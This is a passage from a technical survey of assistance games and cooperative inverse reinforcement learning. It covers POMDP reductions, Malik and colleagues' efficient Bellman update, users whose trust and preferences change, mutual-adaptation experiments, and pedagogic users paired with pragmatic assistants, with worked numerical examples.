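An assistance game becomes much simpler once the user's policy is given. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) use a cooking example in which a user wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or a soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the assistant does not know which. At every step, the user and the assistant each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing, and both receive a reward of 1 if they complete the right recipe.

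Suppose that the user picks ingredients by looking only at the recipe they want and at what is already on the table. Write x for what is on the table and θ for the recipe. The probability that the user takes action a_U and the situation changes to x′ is then

P(x′, a_U | x, θ, a_A) = π_U(a_U | x, θ) × T(x, a_U, a_A, x′)

and θ stays the same. Everything on the right is known in advance, so the assistant faces a POMDP with θ as the hidden variable, as in the hidden-goal MDP.

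Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, call this problem an assistance POMDP and credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with proving that solving it is the same as finding a best response to the fixed user policy. The reduction works for any fixed policy that depends on the state and θ, even if the user makes mistakes, but it gives only the best response to that policy. In the habit example, that is 2 clicks for a user with habit A.

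An assistance POMDP can still be very large. Laidlaw and colleagues study an assistant that helps build houses in the video game Minecraft, where θ, the finished house, has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values.

### A coordinator for both agents

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how to turn an assistance game into a POMDP without fixing the user's policy first. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything that the user and the assistant both see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and the user a decision rule, which lists one action for every possible θ. The user takes the action listed for their actual θ. The coordinator sees that action and rules out every θ for which the rule listed a different one.

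Suppose the two recipes in the cooking example are equally likely. Under the decision rule "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup", a user who prepares bread must want a sandwich, so the coordinator knows the goal. Under the rule "bread in either case", the same action leaves the probability of a sandwich at one half. The information an action provides therefore depends on what the user would have done with a different goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes it as a distinctive feature of assistance games that the change in the assistant's belief depends on the user's entire policy as well as on the observed action.

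The coordinator is a single decision-maker with one hidden variable, θ, so its problem is a POMDP, and solving it gives the joint optimum of the game. This POMDP has only |S| × |Θ| states, where Θ is the set of possible values of θ. In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator's hidden state would also have to include all of each agent's private observations, but in an assistance game θ is the only private information. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief, except that the user's policy also depends on θ.

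The user's policy in the pair depends on the assistant's belief because a user who has already made their goal clear no longer needs to signal it. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the same paper for a stronger simplification, in which the user's policy depends only on the state and θ. This can lose reward unless the state records enough of what has happened.

The coordinator has few states but an enormous number of actions. With |A_U| user actions there are |A_U|^|Θ| decision rules, and each coordinator action pairs one of these rules with an assistant action. The cooking example has 4² = 16 rules and four assistant actions, or 64 combinations. A user with three possible clicks and 226 possible folders has 3²²⁶ rules, or roughly 10¹⁰⁸.

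### A faster update

Malik and colleagues remove the decision rules from the search. A POMDP planner compares conditional plans, which specify what the assistant does now and how it will respond to each possible user action. Because a plan determines what follows each user action, the planner can compute the user's best action separately for each θ.

One plan for the assistant is to prepare meat now, then bread if the user prepared bread, or tomatoes if the user prepared tomatoes. Under this plan, a user who wants a sandwich gets a reward of 1 by starting with bread and 0 by starting with tomatoes. A user who wants soup gets 0 by starting with bread and 1 by starting with tomatoes, since they can add the missing bread at the second step. The planner keeps the decision rule that gives each user their best first action and discards the other 15 rules.

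In symbols, let s stand for the situation together with θ, let a_A be the assistant's present action, and let v(a_U) be the plan it will follow after the user does a_U. If α_v(a_U)(s′) is the value of that later plan from s′, the value of each user action is

Q_U(s, a_U) = Σ_s′ T(s, a_U, a_A, s′) α_v(a_U)(s′)

and the value of the whole plan is

α(s) = R(s) + γ max over a_U of Q_U(s, a_U)

Malik and colleagues prove that this update still leads to an optimal policy, and that it reduces the time and memory for each step of value iteration by a factor of |A_U|^|Θ|. In the folder example, the planner would compare 226 × 3 = 678 values of Q_U for each plan instead of checking 10¹⁰⁸ decision rules. It would still have to search the assistant's own plans, whose number also grows quickly.

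They timed both versions of exact value iteration on the cooking problem with two ingredients.

| Number of recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the standard version had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. The same idea improved approximate planners. With four recipes and four ingredients, a tree search with the modified update earned an average reward of 0.63 from 30,000 samples, compared with 0.43 for the ordinary search, though both averages varied a good deal.

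The new update also allows for users who do not always choose the best action. The planner replaces the maximum with an average over the user's actions, weighted by how likely the user is to take each one given the values Q_U. The Boltzmann distribution is one way to set the weights. Fern and colleagues also used that distribution, but they calculated the action values as if the user would finish the task without help. Malik and colleagues' values include the help that the assistant's plan will provide, so the simulated user anticipates the assistant.

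### When the user does not follow the plan

The coordinator's solution is a plan for two agents, but the designer controls only one of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction assumes one can program both agents to follow the joint policy, which they call clearly infeasible in reality.

In the habit example, the coordinator picks B for both agents and expects to save 3 clicks. If the designer installs that assistant for a user who keeps browsing through folders, it saves nothing, whereas the single-agent solution would save 2 clicks. Preparing for B saves more clicks on average only if the probability that the user will adopt habit B is more than two thirds. A game can also have several optimal pairs. If A and B both saved 3 clicks, the two agents could not tell from the calculation which pair to aim for.

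*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies whether two separate learners can reach a good pair of policies through repeated play. In each round, the user sees θ and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. Their rewards are compared with those of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight.

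The best user policy is easy to find for any given assistant policy, so the search only needs to cover assistant policies. Each assistant policy pairs every user action with a response, and for a given θ the user picks the best pair. An extra pair adds less value when the set already contains good ones. This property, called submodularity, allows an efficient algorithm to guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best joint reward, apart from a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as play continues. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

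To reach this level without a coordinator, the user runs the joint calculation privately, follows their own half of the result and rarely changes policy. The assistant only needs to know its own actions, the user's actions and the reward it received, but it has to learn fast enough to adapt after each change. If the two agree beforehand on a code the user can use to announce a new policy, the shortfall after T rounds grows roughly as T^(1/2) instead of T^(3/4).

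The theorem shows that separate learners can coordinate if the user follows the prescribed algorithm, but people do not choose between browsing and searching that way. It also guarantees only 63 per cent of the joint optimum. In the habit example, that is a saving of 1.9 clicks, less than the 2 that the pair already saves with habit A.

### Whether the second decision-maker is needed

Gori and colleagues argue that the designer should model assistance as a two-agent problem, while the assistant running on the user's computer solves a single-agent one. They accept the single-agent problem because current algorithms can rarely solve anything harder. The second decision-maker is still useful in design, because the two-agent description supplies the model of the user in the assistant's POMDP.

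In the habit example, suppose one designer takes the user model from records, in which the user always browses. Another designer works out what the user would do under each assistant policy, and concludes that the user would browse if given shortcuts and search if given completions. Both then solve a problem with one decision-maker, and only their user models differ. The first assistant saves 2 clicks and the second saves 3, if the second designer is right about the user.

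A single-agent model can also use the second designer's rule, since an explicit rule can go into the transition function like any other habit. But the designer first needs to obtain the rule, and the game is useful for this when the assistant has not been built and no data exist on how people would respond to it. In the game, their response follows from the assumption that they pursue their own reward and understand what the assistant will do. If this assumption is wrong, the records are a better guide to how people will respond.

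The calculation by Malik and colleagues gives a more technical reason to keep the user as an agent during planning. Their user responds to the assistant's plan itself, a case that state augmentation could not handle. The coordinator's POMDP has fixed transition probabilities, but its single decision-maker chooses for both agents. The user's half of the solution becomes a fixed prediction that the assistant can treat as part of its environment only after planning is over.

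Much published work that starts from two agents does not need the second one in this sense. In BIGPoint, the simulated user moves towards the target with a fixed error rate, whatever the assistant's policy. Gori and colleagues' other worked example, the teacher of foreign words, uses a fixed formula for forgetting. Both could equally be written as POMDPs with hidden variables, though the two-agent notation makes the assumptions about the user explicit and easy to replace. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise begin with an assistance game, then fix the user's policy to a model trained to imitate people and look for the best response to it. Their assistant can learn from the user's actions, but the simulated user never changes its policy to suit the assistant during training.

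## Users who learn and adapt

The reduction to a single-agent problem works for any fixed user policy, but people change their policies. They get better at a task, lose trust in an assistant that makes bad suggestions, and work around software that hinders them. Each of these changes the transition probabilities that the assistant has planned for or is trying to learn.

Take the shortcut to a folder three clicks away. A user who accepts it needs 1 click, one who refuses needs 4, and at first the user accepts 70 per cent of offers, so an offer takes 1.9 clicks on average. After several wrong offers, acceptance falls to 20 per cent. An offer now takes

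0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.4 clicks

against 3 if the assistant stays silent. (The numbers in this example are again invented.)

An assistant that never discards old data will be slow to stop offering shortcuts. If the user accepted 70 of the first 100 offers and now accepts one in five, the assistant's estimate of the acceptance rate reaches the break-even rate of one third only after another 275 offers, which waste 110 clicks. The usual convergence proofs for trial-and-error learning require this slowness, because they have the agent give each new observation less and less weight. This averages out chance variation, but it makes sense only if the true rate is fixed. If the assistant instead gives every new observation a constant weight of 0.1, it will typically stop after about 13 offers, but its estimate will keep fluctuating, typically by about 0.1 around the true rate. Once either assistant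 stops offering shortcuts, it gets no more data on acceptance and cannot find out whether the user would welcome them again.

The credit assignment problem arises if this user gives up on shortcuts and types folder names instead. If typing takes as much effort as 1.5 clicks, and closing the unwanted offer takes one more, total effort falls from 3.4 clicks to 2.5, and the assistant may credit its shortcuts with the 0.9 clicks saved. Offering no shortcuts in a random tenth of dialogs would expose the error, because the user needs only the equivalent of 1.5 clicks in those. But this test is run after the user has formed the new habit, so it cannot show how the user would have worked if the assistant had offered good shortcuts from the start.

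### Adding trust to the state

The designer can repair the example by adding the user's trust to the state, a technique called state augmentation. Trust is either high, when the user accepts 70 per cent of correct shortcuts, or low, when the user accepts 20 per cent. The user always recognises a wrong shortcut and closes it. When trust is high, each wrong shortcut has a one-in-four chance of making it low. Trust becomes high again when the user accepts a correct shortcut. These rules never change, so the assistant again has a stationary problem.

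The new variable makes the assistant more careful while trust is high. If the assistant has only an even chance of being right, an offer takes an average of 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 4 = 2.95 clicks, and a myopic assistant would make it to save 0.05 clicks. But if the user loses trust, the assistant needs five correct offers on average to regain it, and each takes 1.5 clicks more than it would with a trusting user, or 7.5 in all. The uncertain offer therefore saves 0.05 clicks now but adds an average of 0.5 × 0.25 × 7.5 = 0.94 clicks later.

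Offering a shortcut to a distrustful user can be worthwhile even though it loses clicks at first. A shortcut certain to be correct wastes 0.4 clicks on average, but it has a 20 per cent chance of restoring trust, after which each further offer of this kind saves 1.1 clicks. If at least two more such dialogs are to come, the expected gain is at least 0.2 × 2.2 = 0.44 clicks, more than the 0.4 wasted, so the assistant should make the offer. Like the assistant with the outdated estimate, it may therefore keep offering shortcuts that the user mostly refuses, but only when it is sure they are correct.

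The assistant cannot observe trust directly, so the problem is a POMDP. If the probability of high trust starts at 0.5, one refusal of a correct shortcut lowers it to 0.27. The assistant's behaviour depends on what has happened, but its policy never changes, so Gori and colleagues would call it reactive. They use "adaptive" only for systems whose policy changes over time, and "reciprocal adaptation" when the user's policy also changes in response.

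Nothing here requires a second decision-maker. What it requires is that the designer knows how trust rises and falls.

### Helping someone who is still learning what they want

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) consider a user who is still learning what they prefer, such as someone trying several ways of arranging a desk. A robot that treats every arrangement as a settled preference will draw the wrong conclusions about what the user wants.

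A multi-armed bandit is a choice among several options that pay random rewards with unknown averages. (The name comes from the levers of slot machines.) In the assistive version, each round goes as follows:

1. The user suggests an option, based on the rewards so far.
2. The robot sees the suggestion and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The user sees which option the robot picked and what it paid. The robot never sees the payoff.

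The measure of failure is regret, the total reward lost compared with always picking the best option.

A robot has a harder time helping a user who is still learning which option is best than one who already knows and occasionally makes mistakes. If the user already knows, the robot can pick whatever the user has suggested most often, and Chan and colleagues prove that its total expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds it plays. Even a learner that sees every payoff cannot achieve this in general, because its regret grows at least with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A robot helping a learner knows no more about the payoffs than that, so its problem is at least as hard.

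The same rule can fail permanently if the user is learning. Suppose a familiar option always gives a reward of 0.5, and a new one gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The user tries the new option first and always suggests the option with the better average so far. One time in five, the first try gives nothing. The user goes back to the familiar option, the robot (which settles ties in favour of the latest suggestion) follows, and neither ever tries the new option again. From then on, they lose 0.3 per round on average. Each time the user suggests the familiar option, the robot's apparent evidence that it is the best grows stronger.

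Chan and colleagues prove more generally that if a user always suggests the option that has done best so far, this robot is inconsistent in some bandits, meaning that the pair's average regret per round does not shrink to zero. The robot should instead retry every option from time to time, at ever longer intervals, and otherwise pick the one suggested most often. The retries give the user experience that the user would not have sought. The pair is then consistent as long as the user suggests the option with the best average more often than any other.

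A user who learns poorly can be easier to help than one who learns well. Under the crude strategy "win-stay, lose-shift", a user repeats an option that has just given a reward and switches at random after one that hasn't. A user who follows it alone never settles on the best option. But if rewards are either 0 or 1, the robot can infer the last reward exactly from each suggestion, and so can play as well as if it saw the rewards itself. Chan and colleagues also show that, to pick the best of N equally promising options with an error rate of at most f, the robot needs suggestions that carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which option is best. For four options and a 10 per cent error rate, that is 0.8 bits.

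Their simulations used four options, 50 rounds and 100,000 runs for each combination. They trained a neural network as the robot, once for each learning strategy and once on the assumption that the user already knows the best option. The table shows how much the robot increased total reward compared with no help.

| How the user learns | Robot trained for this strategy | Robot that assumes the user knows the best option |
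|---|---|---|
| Picks the best average so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option with the probability that it is the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might still turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal strategy (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Help that ignored the user's learning was worse than no help in four cases out of five. (The small loss in the last row of the middle column occurred because the robot was trained only approximately and the user in that row needs no help.) The cause was poor inference. For three of the five strategies, a robot that ignored learning had a worse estimate of the payoffs after only five suggestions than before it had seen any.

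Modelling the wrong kind of learning can also harm the user. A user who picked the option with the best average so far gained only from the robot trained for that strategy, and lost 2.18 with the robot trained for Thompson sampling. The robot trained for the best-average strategy helped all four kinds of learner who had something to gain. This is useful when a designer doesn't know how a user learns, but Chan and colleagues tested only simulated users and name the lack of realistic human strategies as a major limitation.

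In all these cases, the robot's best response is the solution of a POMDP. Its hidden state consists of the payoffs and the user's beliefs about them, and the user's learning rule determines the transitions. A single-agent model was therefore enough when it included the correct learning rule, and the failures came from leaving the rule out or getting it wrong.

### Partners who may come round

*Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines co-adaptation as a process in which two or more partners simultaneously change their behaviour or mental models as they work together. Much of the evidence comes from work with robots. The review *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) lists experiments on rehabilitation, on navigation, and on a person and a robot carrying a table.

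*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) presents the best-known decision model of a user who adapts. A person and a robot have to turn a table to get it through a door. The robot does better facing the door because its sensor then has a clear view, but the person doesn't know this and may prefer to turn the table the other way. If they push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

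Their model of the person has one hidden number, the adaptability α. When the person and the robot disagree, the person switches to the robot's way with probability α and otherwise insists on their own. The robot considers five values of α, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. If it starts out believing each is equally likely, its average estimate is 0.5. Each time the person insists, Bayes' rule multiplies each value's probability by 1 − α, so the average drops to 0.25 after the first disagreement and 0.17 after the second. The robot therefore begins by insisting on its own way, which both tests whether the person will switch and gives them a reason to, and gives in once it has enough evidence that they won't.

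Nikolaidis and colleagues ran the experiment online with videos of the table and analysed the answers of 69 people who had initially preferred the worse direction. In the mutual-adaptation group, 57 per cent ended up turning the table the robot's way, compared with 26 per cent of those whose robot had learned their preference by trading roles with them. Everyone in a third group adapted, because their robot never gave in and they could not finish otherwise, but they rated it less trustworthy than the mutual-adaptation group rated theirs. The two groups' satisfaction did not differ significantly.

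In a pilot study with 30 people, the robot's model assumed that a person's choice depended only on the previous step. In 23 per cent of cases, the person and the robot kept switching directions at the same moment, like pedestrians who step aside to the same side. When the person then returned to their original direction, this matched the robot's previous move, so the robot wrongly inferred that a stubborn person was adaptable. Some participants were strongly dissatisfied. Including three steps of history in the state instead of one corrected the inference but enlarged the model to 3,670 states.

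Two follow-up experiments tested whether adaptability is as stable as the model assumes. In the first, with 58 participants, people who had insisted on their own way of moving the table were also less likely to give way to the robot in a corridor, which suggests a lasting trait. In the second, with 43 participants, Nikolaidis and colleagues expected stubborn people to trust the robot more over repeated trials and then to adapt more, but found no support for this.

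Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, applied the idea to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The person's goal can change in their model, whereas it was fixed in the joystick model of Javdani and colleagues. If the person thinks with probability 0.8 that the arm is heading for the right-hand bottle, and α is 0.5, they will switch to that bottle with probability 0.4.

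The joystick doesn't move the arm directly, so a robot rewarded only for getting the better bottle would ignore the person. The designers therefore gave it a penalty of 0.32 for each step of disagreement, along with rewards of 11 for the better bottle and 10 for the other. Without discounting, the extra reward for the better bottle outweighs the penalty for three steps of disagreement but not four.

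Fifty-one people took part, in three groups. Each chose a bottle, and the experimenters then made the other one the robot's preferred goal. With the mutual-adaptation robot, 9 of 16 people ended up at the robot's bottle in the last of three trials, and 12 of 16 did so at least once. With a robot that helped them towards their own choice, only 2 of 17 ever switched. People trusted the mutual-adaptation robot significantly more than one that always went to its own bottle. Their trust in it was not significantly lower than in the robot that followed their choice, though a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups this small. The higher performance scores also call for caution, because the experimenters decided which bottle counted as better.

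Gori and colleagues point out that this line of work starts with two agents but ends with a single-agent POMDP in which some parts of the state are visible and others hidden. The modelled person has no reward or plan of their own and adapts by switching with a fixed probability. This rule was enough to predict and influence what many people did.

### Learning the law of trust from data

The folder example used invented rules for trust. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, estimated such rules from people's behaviour. Their participants supervised a simulated robot that picked objects off shelves. The robot could try alone or ask the supervisor to steer it, and the supervisor could interrupt an attempt that looked risky. The team scored 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, 1 if it asked for help, 0 if the supervisor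 interrupted and −4 if it failed.

In the first experiment, the robot asked for help at random. It succeeded in 97 per cent of its attempts on easy objects and 75 per cent on hard ones. Mangalindan and colleagues fitted a model to data from 33 people who each completed 71 trials, after excluding 6 others for inattention and similar problems. The model treats trust as a hidden state, either high or low. Supervisors with high trust let the robot try a hard object with probability 0.94, and those with low trust did so with probability 0.43. A failure on an easy object turned high trust into low with probability 0.71, compared with 0.33 for a failure on a hard one. Success on a hard object restored lost trust with probability 0.64, while success on an easy one had no effect on it.

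The best policy for this model asks for help with hard objects unless the probability of high trust is above about 0.73. An attempt at a hard object earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average if the supervisor doesn't interrupt. The chance of interruption lowers this to 1.18 with a trusting supervisor and 0.54 with a distrustful one. Asking always earns 1 point, which equals the average score for an attempt when the probability of high trust is about 0.73. This calculation counts only the next trial, yet it gives almost the same threshold as planning ahead. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from predicting when the supervisor will interrupt, and little from building up trust for later.

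Mangalindan and colleagues compared this trust-aware robot with one that ignored trust and used the average interruption rate. At that rate, trying a hard object alone earns 1.02 points, slightly more than the 1 point for asking for help, so the second robot never asked. Eighteen new participants worked with both robots in random order. The median score was significantly higher with the trust-aware robot (84 versus 69), and participants also reported trusting it more afterwards. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, because the fitted law still worked for new people and a policy the first group had never encountered.

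Parts of the law are still uncertain. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking for help with a hard object can itself repair trust, but they estimate the probability of this at 0.13, with an uncertainty of 0.17. Low trust was rare, so they had few chances to observe how people recover from it. The single-agent model was sufficient here as well, since its supervisor reacts with fixed probabilities and only the robot plans.

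### When the machine is learning too

All these robots follow a policy that the designers computed in advance. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) describes three experiments in which the machine adjusted itself while people were adjusting to it. Participants moved a cursor left or right to make a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor's position, h, and on a number, m, that the machine chose and participants could not see. The machine had a different objective. Each experiment had 20 participants, recruited online.

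The first experiment varied how fast the machine reacted. When it held m at −0.2, people settled near h = −0.2, which is an equilibrium. When it reacted almost at once, m in effect always equaled h, and people moved to about h = 0.2. Chasnov and colleagues call this a human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side moves first and takes the other's reaction into account. By their cost formula, a person's cost is 0.144 at the first point and 0.08 at the second. People had learned how the bar responded to their movements, including the machine's reaction.

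In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people responded to changes in m and then chose its best rule given that estimate. People adapted to the new rule and the machine estimated again, for ten rounds. The rules moved towards a state in which each side's expectation of the other is correct. This left the people better off and the machine worse off, though the shift in the positions themselves was not statistically significant.

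In the third experiment, the machine set m to a multiple of h, tried two slightly different multiples in successive trials, and changed the multiple in whichever direction lowered its own cost. The theory predicts that the multiple should end at 5/11, because when m = (5/11)h, the terms in the person's cost that pull h to one side cancel exactly. The person's best position is then h = 0, which is also where the machine's cost is lowest. After ten adjustments, the machine's costs were not significantly different from the lowest possible, although its multiple had not quite reached the predicted value. The participants still chose well given what they saw, but the machine had changed the options available to them. At the predicted point, a person's cost is 0.096, compared with 0.08 if m followed h exactly.

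These people were responding to the machine's rule as a whole, which an ordinary MDP cannot represent. Chasnov and colleagues needed a game with two decision-makers to predict where the two sides would settle, but the machine in the third experiment did not need to model the person as a decision-maker. It treated each rule as a single action, measured how well the rule met its objective after people had adapted, and searched for a better one. As long as people respond to each rule in a regular way, this is again a single-agent problem, in which the machine chooses rules instead of moves.

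The setting may partly explain that regularity. The task had one dimension, each session took under 15 minutes, and the experimenters supplied the cost function. Chasnov and colleagues note that the person and the machine could in principle reason about each other's learning indefinitely. They did not observe this, and suggest that limited computing resources on both sides may be why. Participants also couldn't see what the machine was doing, so they had little opportunity to influence what it learned.

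## Users who teach the assistant

A user who knows that an assistant is watching can choose actions to inform it. Someone training a household robot to make coffee may open a cupboard they don't need, just to show it where the spare beans are. The hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues leaves out this motive, because its user acts as if the assistant were not there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see this as the main difference between that model and their assistance game, in which both agents share a reward that only the user knows. The user in the game benefits when the assistant understands them, so they have a reason to teach it.

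### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the incentive with a game. The user first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees this and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the user and a staple 1 − θ. The robot initially believes that all values of θ from 0 to 1 are equally likely.

Suppose the robot expects the user to make whatever is worth most at that moment. If the user makes two staples, the robot infers that θ is below 0.5, and the average of the remaining values is 0.25. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot should act on this average. It therefore makes 90 staples, which it expects to be worth 90 × (1 − 0.25) = 67.5, whereas 50 of each are always worth 50. By the same reasoning, the robot makes 90 paperclips if the user makes two. If the user makes one of each, which is the best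 immediate choice only if θ is exactly 0.5, the robot makes 50 of each.

The table shows the results for a user with θ = 0.49, who slightly prefers staples.

| User makes | Value | Robot makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

Choosing two staples is best for the first move alone, but it leads the robot to overestimate how much the user prefers staples. The user can instead give up 0.02 on the first move to show that they are nearly indifferent, and gain 4.10 on the second.

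The range of values in which teaching pays follows from the totals. One of each always leads to 51, because the values of a paperclip and a staple add up to 1. Making two of the preferred item leads to 92 items of that kind, worth 92 × max(θ, 1 − θ). Teaching is therefore at least as good when

51 ≥ 92 × max(θ, 1 − θ), which means 41/92 ≤ θ ≤ 51/92

or roughly from 0.446 to 0.554. A robot that knew θ would make 50 of each in a slightly wider range, from 4/9 to 5/9. Near the edges of that range, the user's loss on their own two items outweighs the gain from teaching.

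The robot's rule remains correct when users teach in this way. A choice of one of each still implies an average θ of 0.5, and a choice of two staples now implies that θ is below 41/92, so 90 staples is still the robot's best response. The two policies form an equilibrium in which the user does not behave as the robot originally assumed.

The example proves that the incentive exists, but the gain is small. If all values of θ are equally likely, only 11 per cent of users have a reason to teach, and the average total over all users rises from 69 to about 69.3.

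The robot in this game responds well to teaching even though its designer assumed an oblivious user, but this is partly luck. Under that assumption, the probability that a user makes one of each is zero, so the robot's response to that choice doesn't affect its expected reward. An optimal robot could just as well respond by making 90 paperclips. No user would then gain from making one of each, and the designer would never see anyone teach.

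Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated users who steered a robot across a grid while it tried to learn which areas were valuable. The robot then had to navigate by itself from a random starting point. A user who maximised reward during the demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A teaching user visited the second-best area as well. The researchers computed the teaching path by rewarding it for visiting places similar to those the robot would expect a user with the true preferences to visit. Across 500 random sets of preferences in each condition, the robot did significantly better after teaching paths.

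Teaching worked best when the robot modelled the user as moderately reliable. It learned nothing from the path if it assumed the user acted randomly. If it assumed the user acted perfectly, many different preferences predicted the same path, so the user could not show the robot which one was right.

### Pedagogic users and pragmatic assistants

A pedagogic user chooses actions partly for what the assistant will learn from them. A pragmatic assistant takes this into account when it interprets the user's actions, while a literal assistant assumes that the user is only trying to complete the task. The terms come from research on teaching and conversation. In conversation, listeners routinely consider why a speaker chose one expression over another.

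The two kinds of reasoning depend on each other. How much an action helps the user depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on when the user would choose it. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, look for a pair of policies in which the two agree. Their user chooses action a_U with a probability proportional to

exp(β Q(s, b, a_U, a_A; θ))

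where b is the assistant's belief, a_A is its current action and β determines how reliably the user picks good actions. This is the Boltzmann user model, and Q includes the assistant's later help, as in Malik and colleagues' planner. The assistant uses the same probabilities in Bayes' rule. An ordinary POMDP planner receives the observation probabilities as input, whereas here they depend on the values that the planner is still computing. Fisac and colleagues solve the problem backwards from the last step, matching choices and interpretations at each one.

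In their cooking example, a user wants soup but the robot believes the goal is salad. Both dishes need tomatoes and bread, but only salad needs spinach. The user could add spinach but waits instead. A literal robot assumes that the user acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, so it still believes the goal is salad. A pragmatic robot reasons that a user who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make this clear, so it concludes that the user wants soup. The user acts the same way with both robots, but only the pragmatic one finishes the right dish.

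Fisac and colleagues also calculated how often the pair would cook the right dish when there were four recipes and the robot initially considered them equally likely.

| How reliably the user chooses | User ignores what the robot infers, robot is literal | User is pedagogic, robot is pragmatic |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always the best action | 71% | 100% |

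A pedagogic user who made occasional slips (β = 5) did better with a pragmatic robot than a perfect user did with a literal robot. The users were simulated and behaved exactly as their robot assumed. Both the user and the robot change between the columns, so the table does not show how well a pragmatic robot would do with users who do not teach.

### One round of reasoning

Solving for the full equilibrium is too slow for an assistant that has to respond immediately. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies a class of games in which a much shorter calculation gives the same result. It takes four steps:

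1. Work out how a user with each possible goal would act alone.
2. Work out how a literal robot would interpret and respond to each action.
3. Work out which action a pedagogic user would choose when dealing with that literal robot.
4. Have the real robot interpret actions as coming from this pedagogic user.

In the paper's example, a user and a robot each add one block to a stack of two. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

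A literal robot can make it impossible to build shape A. A user who wants A will put a block at the side, but a user who wants B is equally likely to start at the side or on top. If the robot's initial probability for A is b, Bayes' rule raises it after a side block to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, the robot's belief that the user wants A is one third. It still considers B more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the user starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want B. Whenever b is below one third, the user has no move that leads to shape A. Even if the robot expects the user to be more rational, its belief in A does not rise.

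Step 3 assumes that the literal robot usually picks the better response but sometimes errs. The calculation uses b = 0.2 and sets the robot's reliability to 1.

| User's block | Probability that the robot adds a side block | Expected points if the user wants A | Expected points if the user wants B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.34 | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | 0.88 | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A user who wants B now prefers to start on top, because that leaves the robot less uncertain. Only a user who wants A starts at the side, so the real robot can treat a side block as a clear signal for A, whatever it believed before.

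One round of this reasoning is provably optimal under two conditions, in the limit where both agents always choose the best action. Every goal must have at least one signalling action that is not the best choice for any other goal, and signalling must not reduce the pair's reward. The run time then grows in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, user actions and robot actions.

These conditions exclude many ordinary interfaces. If every goal needs its own action, there cannot be more goals than actions, so a user with three possible clicks could not signal in a single step which of 226 folders they want. The paperclip game also fails to meet the conditions, because the user with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 to teach.

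The result also depends on how often the user slips. For shape B, the two choices are worth similar amounts, 1.76 and 1.32 points, and a user who sometimes picks the worse one makes the choice weaker evidence of which shape they want. If the robot assumes a user with β = 5, a side block raises its belief in A from 0.2 to about 0.71, which is enough for it to build the right shape. With β = 1, the belief rises to only about 0.31.

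The last step is again a single-agent problem, with a user model derived from how a person would act with a simpler assistant. Under the two conditions, that person would have no reason to behave differently once the pragmatic robot replaced the literal one.

### Instructions and answers

People who give instructions usually leave out what the listener can infer. If someone walking to a locked door asks for "the red key" and there are three red keys, they want the one that opens the door. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that interprets such requests in context.

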